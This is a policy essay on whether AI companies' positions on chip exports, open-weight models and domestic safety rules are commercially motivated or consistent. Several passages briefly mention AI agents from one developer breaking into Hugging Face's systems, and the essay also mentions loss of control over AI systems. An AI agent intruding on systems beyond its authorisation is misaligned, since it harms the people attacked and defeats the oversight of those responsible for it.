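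The companies' wish to protect their business abroad explains more of the dispute over the Diffusion Rule. Google, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI all had projects abroad or were looking for sites, and they wanted the rule loosened or withdrawn. Anthropic had less to lose from the rule's caps. If Anthropic comes to depend on large data centres in the Gulf or Southeast Asia and still asks for strict caps there, that will be better evidence of a security motive than its 2025 filing.

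OpenAI openly discussed commercial interests in its filing for the AI Action Plan. Lehane wanted export policy to apply a "commercial growth lens" and described the world outside China and its few allies as America's "total addressable market", the business term for everyone who might buy a product.

He also used competition with China to support all five of his main proposals, including one that would have preserved developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material. Authors' objections to the use of their books have no obvious connection with Beijing, so citing China here is consistent with political convenience. Convenience explains his choice of argument better than his choice of request, because OpenAI had business reasons to want copyrighted training data whatever China did.

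### OpenAI's request to restrict Chinese models

In March 2025, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a free open-weight model, Lehane called the company "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". He considered R1 at best on a par with several American models, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. He suggested that security requirements for data centres in the top tier of countries could include a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks.

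The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), by a group of academic researchers, treats Lehane's proposal as a call to ban Chinese models in every top-tier country and describes it as protectionism presented as a defence of democracy. Lehane was more cautious, listing the ban among measures that the requirements "could include", and he may have meant only models with those faults.

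The privacy argument applies to DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to a Chinese company. But Lehane suggested a ban in American companies' own data centres, which can run R1 from downloaded weights without sending anything to China. His concern about hidden manipulation would still apply there. OpenAI would also have a commercial interest in such a ban, because a free model on a customer's own servers competes directly with a paid subscription.

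### The July 2026 letter on open-weight models

Sixteen months later, the Trump administration considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had just released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5.

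On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models are safer because more people can examine them. They also asked the government to address unlawful distillation with targeted measures rather than restrict the technique itself. The letter mentions neither China nor chip exports, so signing it doesn't show whether a company supports selling the H200 in China.

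Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the open-weights letter on the first day, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), all the model developers on the original list already published weights. The split looked like a simple matter of commercial interest, since the letter defended the closed developers' cheapest competitors.

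Of the eight companies compared in the previous section, all but Anthropic eventually signed the open-weights letter. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had signed by 28 July, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes as Anthropic's largest investor, had also signed by then. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version of the letter with later signatures, had more than 270 names by 3 August.

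OpenAI's leaders had expressed sympathy before the company signed. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not oppose a ban outright. The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026) reports that Altman said he was glad to see the letter and that Elon Musk gave it his "full support". Google's reason for signing later is unknown, but it may have needed longer to approve the text.

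Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argues that the companies speaking out against a ban all had a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia's interest is the clearest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that wider use of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*. Open models may especially benefit Nvidia because many companies that run them on their own servers have no in-house chips to use instead. OpenAI and Anthropic are big Nvidia customers but are trying to depend on it less.

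Replit, which sells software built on other developers' models, also signed. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he would welcome. The first signatories also included the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, which have promoted open software for decades. In Yandle's terms, these two groups could be the Baptists in a coalition against regulation.

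OpenAI's signature on the 2026 letter against early restrictions on open models is harder to explain, because in 2025 the company had suggested banning some Chinese models. Its business had changed in between. It released its own open-weight models in August 2025, and in June 2026 the government asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Forlini suggests that OpenAI worried about officials deciding which models companies could offer. But OpenAI may not have changed its mind about China, since a company could sign this letter and still want Chinese models kept out of sensitive data centres.

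A company that stands to gain from an argument may still be right. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents with a commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked their requests, so they switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The incident supports the signatories' claim that defenders sometimes need open models, though one incident cannot show that these models help defenders more than attackers.

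### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 27 July post on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some markets and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

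Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent that, because China might train the most dangerous model in secret. He asked for three other measures: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

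Amodei opposed a ban that would have kept a free rival out of American businesses, even though he acknowledged that it would protect companies like his from competition. His position on the ban is one of the best available tests of whether Anthropic mainly wanted to weaken competitors.

The test has limits. Amodei published his post three days after the letter, when much of the industry had already come out against a ban, so Anthropic had little to lose by opposing one. His alternatives would also have hurt Moonshot by leaving it with fewer chips and less access to Fable's answers. Its models would have been worse for customers everywhere, whereas a ban would have affected only its American users. A developer that cared only about market share might have preferred Amodei's plan.

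Compulsory testing could raise some rivals' costs too. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. If a test took this into account, open models would be less likely to pass. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but that would not help a large developer of powerful open models. He answered that testing should determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

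### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made the best-known accusation against Anthropic on 14 October 2025. Responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was still making the charge ten months later. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, eliminating competition from start-ups and open models.

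Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that he wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics". According to The Decoder, he also defended Anthropic's support for SB 53 as a practical step while Congress had not acted, and pointed to the bill's $500 million revenue threshold.

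The revenue threshold is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. Before Sacks made his accusation, Amodei explained the threshold's appeal in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying that Anthropic wanted neither to hold back competitors nor to be accused of it. He was therefore considering the company's reputation as well as the effect on competitors. Blaming Anthropic for the state laws is also an exaggeration. California's legislators wrote the much stricter SB 1047 without Anthropic's full support, and Anthropic asked them to weaken it.

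Sacks had a stronger point about open models, since a revenue exemption would not protect a large developer of open models from tests that its products might fail. His own background deserves the same scrutiny, although it doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic. He is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups generally benefit from light regulation.

Capture in Stigler's sense also requires a regulator that serves the company. The federal government did little for Anthropic between 2025 and mid-2026. It dropped the Diffusion Rule, approved H200 sales to China and forced Anthropic's best models offline. Nvidia got more of what it wanted from the administration, including the H20 and H200 approvals, though officials had their own reasons.

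Others have accused Anthropic or its competitors of self-interest. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) made this accusation in September, after Amodei called for more measures against China. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which wants access to the chips he would deny it. In November, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raised a similar concern about the big American laboratories, which were warning of risk as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial edge. The timing is suspicious, but Chinese competition doesn't explain Anthropic's warnings well, because the company published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, more than a year before R1 made Chinese open models a serious commercial threat.

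### Positions that cost money

If a company keeps a position that loses it money, that is some evidence that the position is sincere. Anthropic chose to restrict Chinese-controlled companies' access to its services even though this would cost it revenue, according to AllMind's summary of Amodei's October 2025 statement. But the restriction may also have protected Anthropic's business by making it harder for Chinese developers to distil its models.

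Anthropic's warnings about risk may have done the company much more harm. Critics accused it of helping to bring on the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The article cites a Financial Times analysis of official statements, social media posts and articles, which found that about five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic or Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. This doesn't show that the warnings caused the order, and Anthropic probably didn't expect them to. Its behaviour afterwards is more informative. Within weeks of losing access to its own best products, Anthropic was again asking for compulsory testing, though with legal safeguards that the order had lacked.

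Compliance costs alone cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 53. In 2025 both companies sold closed models, rented most of their computing and earned billions of dollars, so the bill would have cost them similar amounts. Anthropic endorsed it. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53* reports that OpenAI's Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom urging him not to drive start-ups out of California, and that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, publicly condemned the letter as misleading.

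The companies' positions could differ because of their beliefs or their customers. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, which may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. If so, supporting safety laws is good marketing, and Anthropic could profit from it without harming any competitor.

Anthropic also became more willing to accept binding rules as it grew. It had mixed views on SB 1047 in 2024 and supported compulsory testing in 2026. Amodei told KQED that the precise tests in the earlier bill would have gone out of date too quickly, which is a plausible reason to prefer the later proposal. But the cost of following the same rules shrank each year relative to Anthropic's revenue, so its growth could have made them easier to accept.

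### What would reveal a motive

Anthropic's security argument and its commercial interest both favour keeping the best chips from Moonshot and DeepSeek, and public filings can't show how much each one motivates its position on chips for China. Nvidia's motives for wanting to sell chips there are equally hard to separate. Huang may sincerely believe that the sales keep the world on American technology, but Nvidia would profit from them whether or not he believes it.

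Internal documents would help, especially any written before a company settled on its public position. A court case or congressional investigation might reveal whether Anthropic's staff estimated how much a ban on the H20 would slow Chinese competitors, or whether OpenAI's staff discussed lost subscriptions when they drafted the passage on DeepSeek. Even these documents might not show a single motive, because Anthropic's security researchers and sales staff could support the same chip bill for different reasons, and two Nvidia executives could have different reasons for opposing it.

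## Is it consistent to restrict rivals' compute and resist rules on one's own?

A company can consistently want chip export controls and few rules at home if some difference between it and its rivals justifies the different treatment. Whether one does depends on why the company wants its rivals restricted. The usual reasons are to keep democracies ahead of China, to contain dangerous systems, and to gain time to make AI safe.

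### The lead argument

The most common argument runs as follows:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain great power over others.
2. The world is much safer if democracies hold that power than if the Chinese government does.
3. Denying China advanced chips slows Chinese developers more than American ones.
4. Rules that slow American developers reduce the American lead.
5. So the United States should deny China the chips and avoid rules that slow its own developers.

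Anthropic stated the first premise in its April 2025 comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, writing that the first nation to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". In May 2026 it wrote that democracies must lead because they can shape the rules and norms for AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump making a similar claim, that "whoever wins AI wins".

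The argument is consistent, because anyone who accepts premise 2 has a reason to treat American and Chinese developers differently. But premise 4 covers only rules that slow development. The argument therefore counts against compulsory approval before release and long waiting periods between models, but it has little force against reporting duties or published safety plans, which take developers little time. OpenAI's complaint that state laws help China has little force against those duties either.

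The argument even supports some domestic rules. A Chinese developer that steals an American model's weights saves months of work, so requiring American developers to guard their weights protects the American lead. Dario Amodei has backed stronger protection against model theft, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Slowing down may also shrink the American lead less than premise 4 suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers by distilling their models, copying proven methods and reading their research. If American laboratories held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer for new material to learn from,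 and the gap might barely change. Limits on American developers' computing power would reduce the lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. Nobody has tried either policy on this scale, so these are informed guesses.

### Abiri's case against racing without rules

The law professor Gilad Abiri examines this use of the race with China in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He accepts that countries are competing and asks whether removing safety rules makes them more secure. On his reconstruction, people who want to win first and regulate later must believe that:

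- a burst of unregulated speed creates a lead that rivals cannot quickly close;
- safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race;
- arriving first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all of these beliefs. He disputes that the American lead will last, citing Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

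His evidence on the cost of rules comes mostly from other industries. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included fixed deadlines and more resources for the regulator.

On security, Abiri argues that deregulation removes protections at home while rivals acquire the same capabilities months later. Unless the law requires it, companies have little reason to label AI-generated video so others can trace it, or to screen orders for synthetic DNA. He fears that, in the longer term, countries will rush to deploy systems they cannot control.

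Abiri attributes to his opponents the view that each month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. One objection is that a company can oppose one costly rule without believing anything so extreme, and OpenAI offered voluntary testing in the 2025 filing he criticises.

His figures on the lead are also weaker than they look. He reports that the gap between American and Chinese models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. When both countries' models approach the top score, the test measures little of the difference between them. A short lead can also persist. If ChinaTalk is right, American developers were still at least six months ahead in 2026, because they kept improving their models while Chinese developers caught up with the earlier ones.

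A lead of even a few months might matter, too. The economics blog Noahpinion suggests that a country with the best AI might be able to hack anyone defended by a weaker model, which could shift the balance of power, though it acknowledges that cyberattacks have not yet decided a war. The Center for China Analysis' *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues instead that no laboratory stays on top for long and that the best Chinese models come within a few percent of American ones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Hacking is one possible answer, but it remains a conjecture.

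The objection I would expect a developer to press hardest concerns delay.

A 9.9-month drug review is longer than China's lag of six or seven months. Abiri himself reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. Developers could keep training new models during a review, so it would set them back by less than its full length. Still, his evidence is stronger support for light, predictable rules than for licensing.

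Abiri's first point is also an argument against chip controls. If leads disappear within months despite the controls, denying China chips achieves little, and he doubts that the controls work for long. A company that cites fast Chinese progress as a reason for lighter rules at home therefore weakens its case for export controls.

### The danger argument

Some supporters of chip controls worry less about who leads than about what the systems could do:

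1. AI systems above a certain scale could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lose control of them.
2. The danger depends on a system's abilities and safeguards, whichever country its developer is in.
3. The danger is serious enough to justify restricting the computing power that Chinese developers can buy.
4. So it is serious enough to justify some control over American developers of such systems.

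Export controls and domestic rules need not be equally strict to be consistent. American officials cannot inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou, so withholding chips is one of the few tools they have there, but they can require a laboratory in San Francisco to report its tests and admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes such duties, including regular risk reports and a published review by an independent evaluator. A developer that supports a chip ban because AI is dangerous can therefore consistently favor only reporting duties at home, but it cannot consistently oppose all domestic rules unless something else already controls the danger in America.

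Developers can reply that they already face outside constraints. Victims can sue them, customers can hold them to contracts, and they already let the government test their models. This reply has some merit, because courts can act before a disaster as well as after one, and the eight states suing OpenAI have asked for action beforehand.

But each of these checks has a gap where the danger is greatest:

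- **Courts.** Damages deter a company only up to what it can pay. Amodei has warned of AI agents causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which could bankrupt most developers. A court that is asked to act early needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it.
- **Contracts.** They protect customers and suppliers, but not a stranger whose computers an AI agent attacks.
- **Voluntary testing.** A developer can withdraw when testing becomes inconvenient. Abiri notes that large AI companies promised the White House tools for tracing AI-generated content, and that their delivery has been "sporadic to nonexistent".

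All three checks existed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so existing accountability does not reliably keep American systems under control. A duty to report tests and incidents would also make the courts more useful by giving them evidence they lack.

Anthropic has not relied on this reply. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it welcomed the safety plans that more than 16 companies had promised, but said that governments needed to enforce transparency about them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei likewise called for both voluntary action and government rules.

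If a Chinese laboratory could prove that its safeguards matched the best American ones, the danger argument alone would not justify denying it chips. Someone who would still deny them is relying on the lead argument. China has required security assessments of public generative AI services since July 2023, according to Abiri, but those rules also enforce "core socialist values", so they are poor evidence that Chinese developers control catastrophic risks.

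### The time argument

Amodei has combined the two concerns. He wants America to stay ahead of China and to use part of its lead to make AI safer:

1. Developers need more time to make very capable AI safe than an all-out race allows.
2. Chip controls lengthen the American lead over China.
3. With a longer lead, American developers can slow down without letting China overtake them.
4. They will in fact use the lead this way.
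5. So chip controls make AI safer.

The idea that a lead helps safety is older than Amodei's essays on pacing. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, said that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because a close race would force both sides to abandon caution. Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argues for staying ahead. Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule cited it in support of using export controls to maintain and strengthen American leadership.

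By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that American developers should slow down, citing the growing use of AI to build new AI and the attack on Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that current models could teach them a great deal. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities. He still wanted to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

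America's lead over China is shorter than the time he wants, and Kumari reports that he accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. In November he wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's critical article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If China kept its pace, a year's delay in reaching critical capabilities would use up the whole lead. ChinaTalk's estimates make this problem smaller, since Chinese developers would also slow down if they had less to copy.

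Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than any likely lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume research slowly and look for ways to slow China down only if negotiations failed. He estimates that chip controls could help but could not provide enough time by themselves.

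### What would make developers spend the lead on safety?

Chip controls do nothing to make premise 4 true. A longer lead lets developers be careful, but it also lets them release more products.

Competition among American companies makes this worse. Suppose that developer A leads, its American rival B is two months behind, and the best Chinese developer is eight months behind:

| Who waits three months | Position of A and B | China's distance behind A |
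|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A leads by two months | 8 months |
| A alone | B leads by one month | 5 months |
| A and B | A leads by two months | 5 months |

China stays behind in every case. But if American developer A waits alone, it loses first place to its American rival B, so A has a reason not to wait even when the United States could wait and still lead China. American developers can safely use that lead to wait only if they wait together.

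The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways AI developers could commit to stopping work when a model proves dangerous. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, have a shared auditor test their models and pause when a model fails, or pause because the law requires it. The last three leave a company less free to change its mind than the first.

The first step in Amodei's September plan was to have evaluators work inside each company and check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Evaluators can expose a broken promise but can't make a company promise to wait. Amodei's second step, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, would do more to solve the problem in the table. He acknowledged that some forms of such limits would be legally difficult without government support.

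In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already keeps a new frontier model out of research on later models for 14 days, apart from safety work, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. As in the example of A and B, Anthropic will wait briefly alone but wants everyone to wait longer. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

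A law needs someone to enforce it, and critics distrust both the industry and the regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told readers to worry about the regulator instead, because Amodei had said little about controlling the officials in charge. Both concerns are reasonable after the June order against Fable 5. They affect how a binding commitment should be designed, but one is still needed. A developer that defends chip controls because they buy time, and then resists every rule that would make it use that time, is asking others to accept premise 4 on trust.

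### Which policies does each argument support?

| Argument | Chips for China | Rules at home | Combination it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Deny them if this slows China more than America | Accept rules that cost little time; protect model weights; resist long delays | Chip controls with domestic rules that give up the lead |
| Danger | Deny them unless China can prove adequate safeguards | Some binding control, with the type open to debate | Chip controls with no effective control at home |
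| Time | Deny them to lengthen the lead | A binding way to make developers use the lead for safety | Chip controls with American developers free to race |

The lead argument can also support selling chips to China. If Nvidia is right that bans mainly strengthen Huawei, premise 3 is false, and someone who wants America to lead should favour those sales while still opposing rules that slow American developers.

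Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, and more dangerous in Beijing's, can consistently support both chip controls and domestic duties, up to the point where another month of delay at home adds more danger from China than it removes in America. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a cautious version of this position, with a longer lead over China, more transparency about AI that automates AI research, and better technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would do little harm if the danger proves smaller than they fear.
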